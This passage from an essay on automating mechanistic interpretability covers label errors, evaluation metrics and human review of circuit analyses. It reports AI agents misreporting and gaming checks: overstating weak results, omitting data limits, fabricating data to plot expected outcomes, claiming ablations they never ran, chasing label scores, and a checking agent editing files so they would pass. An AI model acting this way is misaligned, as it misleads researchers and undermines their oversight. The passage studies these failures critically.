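Their example is a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural. They imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A trained map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb and treat the two as one variable. Copying that variable from "The woman next to the counter" to "The man next to the counter" then pushes the model towards "are". The test would wrongly suggest that the model chooses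 the verb by gender.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. Using linear maps, they found examples in trained models performing subject–verb agreement and two-digit addition. High intervention accuracy is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

Groups of features from an attribution graph are probably less vulnerable, since nobody trained the features to pass the test. But a researcher who tries many groups and strengths on each prompt and reports the best has some of the same freedom. A researcher may also never test the right hypothesis. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that someone has to choose which matches between variables and the network to try, and that the wrong choices can miss real structure.

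Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the Redwood Research post, later commented on it that he still considered its measure the most reasonable one by a wide margin. But he regretted working on faithful explanations at all, because he didn't think anyone had produced a very faithful one for a model that wasn't a toy. He recommends judging methods that use a model's internals by how much they help with practical tasks. That would avoid the difficulties of scoring an explanation, but a method can be useful even if the explanation isn't true.

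### Rerunning the research

All these scores depend on the experiments being run properly and reported accurately. Errors in either are a particular concern when an agent both does the research and writes the report. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, another agent that checks interpretability research by running its code. It looks for contradictions between the evidence and the conclusions, tries to reproduce the results, and tests whether they hold for other models or data.

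They tried it on 30 projects. Agents produced 20 of these (10 replications of published work and 10 answers to open questions), and people produced the other 10. More than 90% of the projects had at least one problem with reproducibility, and 80% had at least one with coherence.

Some of the problems would change how one reads the explanation. In a replication of the work on GPT-2's name circuit, an agent wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit had retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. Another agent claimed to have found an important circuit, but removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts. A third reported a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit that predicts acronyms. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 and traced the difference to the agent's code, which used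 only the first 20 examples, a limit the agent's report didn't mention.

Using the same checklists, human reviewers found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of them and another 51 that the reviewers missed. Part of this advantage comes from checking each project three times and counting a problem if it appeared in any run, while only one person reviewed each project. The reviewers also wrote the paper. Even so, their agreement with MechEvalAgent was above 80%, compared with about 45% for versions of it that could read the report but not the code, or read the code but not run it. This is good evidence that a report alone isn't enough to judge an explanation.

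People still caught 20 problems that MechEvalAgent missed. For example, in a project on how models handle several languages, a reviewer noticed that an agent had presented a figure for a single translation task as if it covered the whole task. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access to the files and monitor them for changes.

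## How do errors in labels add up?

Even well-run experiments can't fix a narrative based on bad labels. Whoever writes the narrative usually has the labels but not the evidence behind them, so a labeling mistake can remain in the finished narrative.

### Following one wrong label

Suppose the Dallas graph contains a feature that responds to large cities across the American South. Two of its five example passages mention Texas, and the others are about Atlanta, Memphis and New Orleans. The explainer would probably label this feature "Texas cities", because Patel and colleagues instruct it to include any recurring name, even one that appears in only a minority of the passages, and to choose a specific place over a broad category.

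GPT-5 mini then groups the features by their labels, without seeing the passages, and puts the mislabelled feature with the real Texas features. "Texas" becomes the group's name because it recurs across the labels. In the final narrative, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which promote "Austin". The narrative includes the mislabelled feature in this two-step computation, although that feature can't help the model choose Austin over Atlanta.

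Later stages can also add errors of their own:

| Stage | Error it can add | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Wrong | "Texas cities" for a feature that responds to Southern cities |
| Description | True of the corpus but not of this prompt | "capital (economics)" |
| Description | Right about the input and silent about the output | "the word 'is'" for a feature that promotes names of capitals |
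| Group | Different roles in one group | Features that promote "Austin" together with features that suppress it |
| Group name | Too broad | "places" for a group of Texas features |
| Narrative | A claim that no label supports | "The model needs the Texas features to answer" |

When a label leaves out a group's output, the omission is easy to overlook because what the label does say is accurate. In the comparison by Arora and colleagues, the human description of the "state" group scored 0.93 on inputs but only 0.48 on outputs. A narrative must describe both inputs and outputs, since a sentence like "Texas features drive 'say Austin' features" connects the output of one group to the input of another.

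A label can also be right about a feature's strongest examples and still fail on a new text. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this on Gemma-3-27B, using features active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. The features were inactive in 7–15% of cases when the English sentence was reworded, depending on the layer, and in 21–30% of cases for Serbian translations. These rates may be somewhat too high, because Karne measured activity only at the last token, and a feature could have been active earlier in the sentence. But they suggest that a narrative based on one wording of the Dallas question may not fit another wording, even if every label in it is reasonable.

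### Eight labels at 90%

Suppose a narrative needs eight labels, each with a 90% chance of being right. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all eight are right is

```
0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43
```

If the errors are not independent, the share of narratives with all eight labels correct can be anywhere from 20% to 90%. It is 20% if no narrative contains more than one mistake, because each label is then wrong in a different 10% of narratives. It is 90% if the mistakes always occur together, so that one narrative in ten has eight wrong labels and the rest have none.

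| Each label is right | All eight right, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 43% | 20% | 90% |
| 95% of the time | 66% | 60% | 95% |
| 99% of the time | 92% | 92% | 99% |

If errors in labels are independent, each label would need to be right about 98.7% of the time for all eight to be right in 90% of narratives. A narrative with eight correct labels could still be wrong about how the groups affect one another.

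At 90% accuracy, a narrative has 0.8 wrong labels on average, whether or not the mistakes are independent. When mistakes tend to occur together, more narratives are completely right, but the rest have more wrong labels each.

The percentage to use in this calculation is hard to know, because label scores don't measure the share of labels that are correct. The scores also depend on how the test is built. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices such as the text corpus and the explainer model affect scores more than the type of autoencoder does.

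In a test called fuzzing, a judge model reads a label and a passage with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 Small features. The passages had been cut so that the token with the feature's strongest activation was nearly always in the middle. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.98, while the language-model judges scored 0.84. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code, and the few informative cases gave no sign that the judges used this shortcut. Even so, because a rule can score 0.98 without the label, a score of 0.9 on this test doesn't mean that 90% of the labels are right.

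### Why mistakes tend to occur together

The same explainer usually writes every label in a graph, using the same corpus and instructions. If it tends to name a specific place when the evidence supports only a region, it will probably do so for several features. Those labels will agree with one another, which makes the mistake harder to notice than a single odd label.

The prompt is another shared influence on the labels. GPT-5 mini may use it only to settle ambiguities, but ambiguous features are the ones it is most likely to mislabel, and the Dallas prompt would push all their labels towards Texas. The rule against taking group names from the prompt can't remove this influence if it is already in the labels. A simple check would be to relabel the features without the prompt and count how many labels still mention Texas.

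Using a second explainer helps less than one might hope, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. Writing labels is a different task, so the 60% may not carry over, but there is no good reason to assume that two strong explainers make independent mistakes.

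Karne found nearly the same pattern of failures with labels from Claude Sonnet and from Gemini Flash Lite, and concludes that the failures probably come from the features rather than the explainer. Both explainers can describe the strongest examples correctly and miss the same exceptions.

### When does grouping correct mistakes?

Grouping can help if a group has many members and their labels are wrong for unrelated reasons. Suppose a group has five members, each label is right 90% of the time, and the group gets the right name whenever at least three of the labels are right. If the mistakes are independent, the group's name is right 99.1% of the time. A narrative about eight such groups would have every name right 93% of the time, compared with 43% for a narrative that relies on eight single labels.

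Shared mistakes remove most of this benefit. Suppose each label is still right 90% of the time, but in 5% of groups all five labels are wrong together. The group name is then right about 95% of the time, and all eight names are right in only 66% of narratives. Adding members wouldn't help much, because taking the majority can't correct a mistake that every member shares.

In an example from another field, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) combined the answers of 15 models by majority vote. The vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

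Grouping by label can also hide errors. When GPT-5 mini forms a group by collecting similar labels, the feature for Southern cities joins the Texas group because its label is wrong. Everything in the group then appears to agree, but as with circular labels, this agreement adds no evidence. The calculation above leaves out this problem because it assumes that right and wrong labels end up in the same group, where a majority of right labels can override the wrong ones.

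ADAG doesn't label each neuron separately, so a wrong label can't put a neuron in the wrong group. But a mistake in a group's input or output description affects the whole group.

Grouping is most likely to hide a mistake when the wrong name is the one readers expect. On the Dallas prompt, readers expect to find Texas and Austin, so they have little reason to question a group called "Texas". The same mistake would stand out if the group were called "Atlanta".

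### A correct summary of misdescribed parts

On AgenticInterpBench, Khan and colleagues found that HyVE with Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.83 for describing whole tasks and 0.59 for describing their parts. This suggests that the narratives were not built strictly from their labels, because a whole-task description built that way should rarely be better than the descriptions of the parts.

The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a partly correct part description earned half marks, while a task description was either right or wrong. Without the half marks, the gap would be wider. At most 59% of the part descriptions can have been fully correct, so about 67 of the 163 must have contained a mistake. Only about 14 of the 84 task descriptions were wrong. If all the flawed part descriptions came from those 14 circuits, each circuit would need almost five parts on average, compared with about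 two for the benchmark as a whole. It is much more likely that many correct task descriptions were based on at least one flawed part description.

The gap also doesn't depend on which model did the grading. GPT-5.4 gave the parts 0.60 and the tasks 0.85, and Gemini gave them 0.67 and 0.90.

This is probably because, as before, HyVE can guess the task from its examples of inputs and outputs. A circuit's task is often even easier to guess in ordinary language models. Gemini misdescribed most parts of Llama-3-8B's addition circuit, but the circuit's purpose is obvious from the prompt "42 + 20 + 15 =".

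A correct conclusion is weak evidence that the rest of a narrative is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 43% of narratives have all their labels right. Of these, 99% reach the correct conclusion, but so do 95% of the narratives with at least one wrong label. Seeing a correct conclusion then raises the probability that all the labels are right from 43% to only 44%. Testing a prediction that depends on the middle of the narrative, such as what happens when California features replace the Texas ones, can give stronger evidence. If 90% of the fully correct narratives pass this test and only 30% of the others do, a pass raises the probability from 43% to 69%.

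For the Dallas prompt, a narrative shouldn't get credit for ending in "Austin", or even for mentioning Texas. The informative claims are those that can't be guessed from the prompt, such as how much the direct path from Dallas contributes.

### Labels for a transformer that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, raise a more basic problem. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A random transformer has learned nothing about language, so it has no circuit for capitals or anything else. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing.

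The scores for trained and random models were often similar, especially for the larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent representation. Scores then fell close to chance, which shows the test can detect some failures.

Labels for features in random models score well mainly because many of those features respond to a single token. One feature in an untrained model was active on the word "papers", and its label correctly mentioned that word. Random weights keep some information about the input token, so an autoencoder can recover it. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in the trained models than in the random ones, where they still responded to only one or a few. The average label score didn't reflect this difference.

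Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score isn't enough to show that an autoencoder's features are part of a learned computation. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

In the LessWrong thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that single-token features are the easiest to label, and that Anthropic had already found many of them in a random one-layer model in 2023. Another blamed the evaluation method and expected features from random models to be much worse on closer inspection. Both replies are compatible with the paper's conclusion, since the commenters defended the autoencoders rather than the scores.

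*SAEBench* (2025) repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B with more kinds of test. The trained model's label scores were only slightly higher, but it did much better at sparse probing, which checks whether individual features can identify a known concept such as sentiment. However, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept parts of the autoencoder random instead of the transformer, and these autoencoders did about as well as fully trained ones on sparse probing and a test of causal editing.

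People can be misled in the same way. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which annotators looked for patterns in the texts that most strongly activated a direction in a model. They found a pattern for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of random sets of sentences. The patterns in the texts were real, but they didn't show that the model used those directions.

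For a circuit narrative, the average label score probably overstates how reliable the important labels are. A feature for the word "capital" is easy to label but adds little to the narrative. The Texas features are more informative because the prompt doesn't contain the word "Texas", which also makes them harder to label. Suppose four of the eight labels are easy and right 99% of the time, while the other four are right 81% of the time. The average is still 90%, and the chance that all eight are right is 41%, close to the earlier 43%. But 95% of the mistakes are in the four harder labels, which the explanation depends on most.

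### Corrupting labels on purpose

Giving a simulator the wrong labels tests whether its score depends on them. When Chen shuffled the labels of 49 GPT-2 Small features, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations fell from 0.331 to 0.013. Completely wrong labels are therefore easy to detect at this stage, but the test doesn't show whether subtler mistakes, such as labeling a feature for Southern cities "Texas cities", would lower the score much.

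In a control, Birardi and Paulo shuffled the group names, and every swap to Texas failed. This comes closer to testing a circuit explanation, but they shuffled all the names at once and measured whether the names could guide an intervention, not whether a written account was still correct.

No published study seems to have corrupted some of the labels in a circuit and measured the effect on the narrative. One could take graphs with well-tested labels, replace one to eight of the labels with either unrelated mistakes or the same mistake repeated, and have an explainer write a narrative for each version. One could then test each narrative's claims with interventions and plot the share confirmed against the number of corrupted labels.

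## Which steps still need a human analyst?

Language models now help at every stage of explaining a circuit, from writing prompts to rating finished graphs. People still make most of the choices that shape the result, and few studies check the models' work in a way that would reveal the errors described above. The usual division of labour looks like this:

| Step | What software or a language model does | What people still do |
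|---|---|---|
| Choosing the behaviour and prompts | Writes variants and searches for unusual cases | Decide what is worth explaining |
| Pruning the graph | Ranks nodes and removes the least influential | Set the threshold |
| Labelling | Writes every label | Check a sample, at most |
| Grouping | Sorts features by label, attribution profile or probe | Define what counts as one role |
| Setting the level of detail | Follows instructions, if there are any | Write the instructions or pick the number of groups |
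| Forming a hypothesis | Proposes a role for each part | Usually write the account of the whole circuit |
| Designing the decisive test | Plans and runs interventions | Notice what the plan fails to test |
| Judging whether the result matters | Rates and filters results | Make the final selection |

### Searching 1,000 graphs

Researchers usually start from a behaviour they already find interesting, but models can help search for things to study. An automated search found the prompt about pills that Arora and colleagues later analysed. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that writes its own sets of prompts and uses them to find candidate features.

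Patel and colleagues tried searching without choosing a behaviour first. They took 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia and had their pipeline annotate a graph for each one, which would cost about $50 at their usual 5 cents per graph. They kept only passages where Gemma-2-2B's most likely next word matched the article and had a probability of at most 80%. This removed the easiest predictions and all the mistaken ones, so the search couldn't have found a computation that leads to a wrong answer.

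GPT-5.4 then rated each graph from 1 to 10 on five scales: hidden intermediate concepts, competing computations, abstraction beyond the words of the prompt, unexpected mechanisms, and anything else of interest. The researchers used the ratings to pick ten graphs for their own review and found two interesting.

The first was for "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continues with "Fork". Groups of features related to rivers were active, although the prompt doesn't mention water. When the researchers let Gemma continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so they suggest that the river features reflect planning ahead. A simpler explanation may be that the features only help to predict "Fork", since "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river. One could test this by suppressing the river features until Gemma has written "Fork", then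 checking whether it still names a river.

The second prompt was "Internationally, La Maison en Petits Cubes won the Academy Award for Best", and Gemma predicted "Animated". The most likely next words each belonged to a different award category, and the graph had a separate group for each. This suggests that Gemma promotes several possible answers in parallel. Patel and colleagues don't report interventions on either graph, so both interpretations are still hypotheses.

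Nobody measured how many interesting graphs the filter missed. If the other 990 were interesting as often as the ten the researchers read, about 200 would be interesting, and the filter would have added nothing. A person could check by reading 50 rejected graphs chosen at random. If none were interesting, we could be about 95% confident that the filter had missed no more than 60.

GPT-5.4 probably also missed some cases because it received the names of the groups and some of the feature labels, but not the edges between them. It had to guess from the names and labels whether a graph contained a chain of reasoning, which is part of what the first scale measures.

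### Checking labels and groups

An algorithm prunes the graph, but a strict threshold can remove the features an analyst is looking for. In one of the 100 questions about capitals, the heavily pruned graph had no features for the intermediate state or country. An analyst who can't find an expected step should check a larger graph before concluding that the model skips it.

Labelling is the most automated step, and the labels are often not good enough to use without review. In a LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked labels that the Delphi library had produced for 50 sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. They judged that 19 of them (38%) failed:

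| Problem | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Describes the input when the feature is mainly about the output | 7 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

The sample is small and comes from a single layer, so the true rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower. The types of failure are more useful than the rate. Only two labels were plainly false, including "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u". A reviewer who only asks whether a label fits its examples would probably miss many of the other failures.

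Automatic scores can't replace this review, because the worse label sometimes scores higher. One feature is active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". A human-written label describing this pattern scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the qualifications in careful labels confuse the scoring model.

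This also affected the agent they built to improve on Delphi. It had a steering tool for finding out what a feature does to the output, but rarely used it because the results didn't raise the score the researchers had set as its goal. On one feature, it tested four theories and then spent 45 attempts rewording the feature's label to gain about 2%.

Grouping has no agreed goal. Arora and colleagues write that it was unclear in advance what makes a good supernode, so they chose criteria to suit their intended uses, such as steering. ADAG keeps neurons with opposite effects apart, but someone who only wants to know where a model represents Texas might reasonably group them together. The right number of groups also depends on the use.

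### Hypotheses are easier than tests

In experiments by Khan and colleagues, good models usually proposed a sensible role for a circuit part but were worse at testing it. Claude Code often skipped the causal test. The HeadVis researchers, by contrast, found the odd-one-out head's real pattern by noticing one example that didn't fit and writing new sentences about it.

Agents can produce this kind of test when their tools require it. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent had a tool that required it to write examples that should not activate a feature as well as ones that should. For a feature that seemed to respond to the word "video", the agent tried sentences about music videos and discovered that the feature responded to recorded evidence instead. Parkhamchuk and Payne found this tool the most useful of those they had built.

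There is similar evidence from research in general. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six language models a snapshot of the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their research proposals with human papers from 2026. As a group, the proposals covered a field's tasks and methods well but rarely included the concrete approaches that researchers went on to use. In blinded reviews, experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas no human paper shared, though a proposal can differ from the published work and still be good. These results suggest that models are better at choosing a direction than at working out exactly what to do, although the benchmark covers four research areas and isn't specific to circuits.

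### What practitioners report

*You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes several months of using agents at Goodfire, an interpretability research company. In one trial, the agent had access to Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, along with a sparse autoencoder and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and was told only to find interesting features related to known biology. One feature it found was active on genes for ribosomal RNA, and human researchers had already chosen the same feature for the Evo 2 paper. The agent could therefore find something that experts considered worth reporting, at least in a field where it could compare features with established knowledge.

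The main problem was that agents were too optimistic about their results. Goodfire describes three forms of this:

- An agent that couldn't download a dataset or fix a bug might generate artificial data and plot the result it expected.
- Agents presented weak results as successes, for example by calling an F1 score of 0.5 a "meaningful signal" or showing the one input in 100 that worked.
- They accepted results that were too good to be true, such as 100% accuracy caused by a bug.

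An agent writing software can run tests to see whether its code works. Research has no equivalent, so an agent has to judge for itself when to doubt a result or give up on an idea. Goodfire says that researchers learn this judgment from experience and that the models lacked it. It expects many of these problems to disappear as models improve.

Goodfire uses a second model to criticise the first one's work. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in an experiment written by Claude Sonnet 4. Goodfire also runs several agents on the same question, since they tend to try different approaches and only one has to find something useful. If they all reach the same conclusion, Goodfire counts this as a replication, although different models can make the same mistake.

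Automated critics also need checking. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan, who co-wrote the MechEvalAgent paper, gives examples of agents that claimed to have done ablations when their code showed they hadn't. Tan argues that automation won't advance interpretability unless researchers also automate some of the evaluation, but that they don't yet have the tools to check those automated evaluators.

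Goodfire found that checking results had become the main bottleneck. It considers a backlog of unchecked experiments less harmful than a backlog of unchecked software, because researchers can continue related work without relying on the results. This makes sense for separate experiments, but less so for circuits, where someone should check the labels before basing a narrative on them.

### Can a model judge what matters?

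People made the final selection in the Wikipedia search, and the best available evidence suggests that they still should. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared pairs of AI safety research proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs. *TASTE* estimates that a human researcher would agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

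With only 92 pairs, the model's score could easily be off by 10 points. The test also used proposals, and finished circuit analyses may be easier to judge. Still, the result gives little reason to let a model decide alone which of 1,000 graphs deserve attention.

### Three views of the analyst's job

Arora and colleagues say circuit analysis must be automated to cover more examples and larger models. They report that ADAG reproduced earlier findings on the Dallas question "without any human needed in the loop at all". The pipeline ran without human help, but people chose the questions, the number of clusters and the criteria for a good cluster. The researchers also had to interpret the results when a cluster's name didn't fit its effect, as with the cluster named "urgent medication reminders".

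Patel and colleagues treat graphs as a source of hypotheses. In their example, graphs and steering provided the first evidence that Claude plans its rhymes in poetry, and other researchers then wrote whole papers on planning. If every interesting graph gets this kind of follow-up, a wrong label wastes time but is unlikely to end up in the final conclusion.

Khan and colleagues see agents mainly as assistants that can suggest roles, design interventions and look for mechanisms that people missed. They argue that nobody should accept a plausible explanation without a successful causal test, and that failed or incomplete tests should stay visible to human reviewers.

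These views are compatible for a single circuit, but they conflict when there are thousands. Human reviewers who checked projects for Bai and colleagues took an average of 2.2 hours per project. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 analyses would take 2,200 hours and remove most of the benefit of automating them, so people have to choose what to check.

### Which tasks could better models take over?

Some of the analyst's decisions depend on what the explanation is for, including what counts as one role, how much detail to include and how many errors to accept. A team trying to prevent harmful medical advice needs groups of components that it can steer, while a linguist studying how a model chooses between "is" and "are" needs groups that reflect grammar. A model could make these decisions too, but only if someone told it what the explanation was for.

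Other steps need a human analyst because models aren't yet skilled enough at them. These include writing code that runs, designing a test that covers the whole hypothesis, and questioning a perfect result. Coding errors will probably disappear first, but more reliable code won't necessarily come with better tests. In HyVE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more reliable code than GPT-5.4 but designed worse tests.

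Agents also lack much of what a researcher knows about a project, because it comes from conversations and abandoned ideas that nobody wrote down for them. Goodfire considers the lack of long-term memory a crucial limitation. Even a very capable model would have this problem if it started each project from nothing.

It is hard to say how large the skill gaps are now, because HyVE and the other studies used models weaker than the best ones of December 2026. HyVE got its best results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Patel and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to write and group labels, and Parkhamchuk and Payne used Claude Haiku 4.5. No one seems to have published a rerun of HyVE with any of the newer models. Kundu's experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 are more recent, but they tested whether it could recognise known kinds of head and compare fine-tuned models, not whether it could explain a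 whole circuit.

### A practical review procedure

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends that experts review a random sample of automatic explanations, for example 5%. The experts shouldn't know whether an explanation was sampled at random, was flagged by an automatic check or had already passed other tests. Otherwise, they may look harder at the flagged explanations and trust the rest too much.

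Checking a fixed percentage of labels doesn't work well for circuits of very different sizes. The pruned Dallas graph has 42 features, so 5% would be two labels. A reviewer should instead check every label that the narrative relies on. For 1,000 graphs with 50 features each, 5% would be 2,500 labels, but a random sample of 200 would be enough to estimate the overall error rate to within about seven percentage points.

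For each label, the reviewer should look at weak activations as well as the strongest ones, and at the tokens the feature promotes. Writing a label before reading the automatic one would also help, since it is easy to agree with a fluent description. The survey suggests generating labels several times, with different explainers, and having a person review any that conflict. This won't catch mistakes the explainers share, so the random sample is still necessary.

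Next, the reviewer should pick the edges that would change the conclusion if they were wrong. For the Dallas narrative, three interventions would cover most of what matters:

1. Set only the Texas features to zero, to see how much "Austin" depends on them.
2. Replace their activity with the activity of the California features on the Oakland prompt, at its normal strength, to see whether the answer becomes "Sacramento".
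3. Set another group of similar size and influence to zero, to see how much of the first effect is general damage.

The reviewer should write down the expected results before running these tests. Testing a few randomly chosen connections that the narrative leaves out is also worthwhile, because otherwise the reviewer can find errors only in what the narrative includes.

Finally, someone else should be able to repeat the work. Bai and colleagues ask for the original plan, the code and data, a walkthrough of the code and the final report. A reviewer who has the plan can see whether an agent quietly switched to a method that gave better results. The code can reveal problems that are missing from the report. In one project, the validation code checked only whether items were on a list, not whether they were valid for the task.

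For a circuit, the record should also include the pruning threshold, the grouping instructions or number of clusters, the exact model versions, and every group and steering strength tried. It should include failed tests next to the claims they were meant to support. The survey adds that automatic findings should come with an estimated error rate and regulators should have earlier analyses re-evaluated when the pipeline improves or the subject model is fine-tuned.
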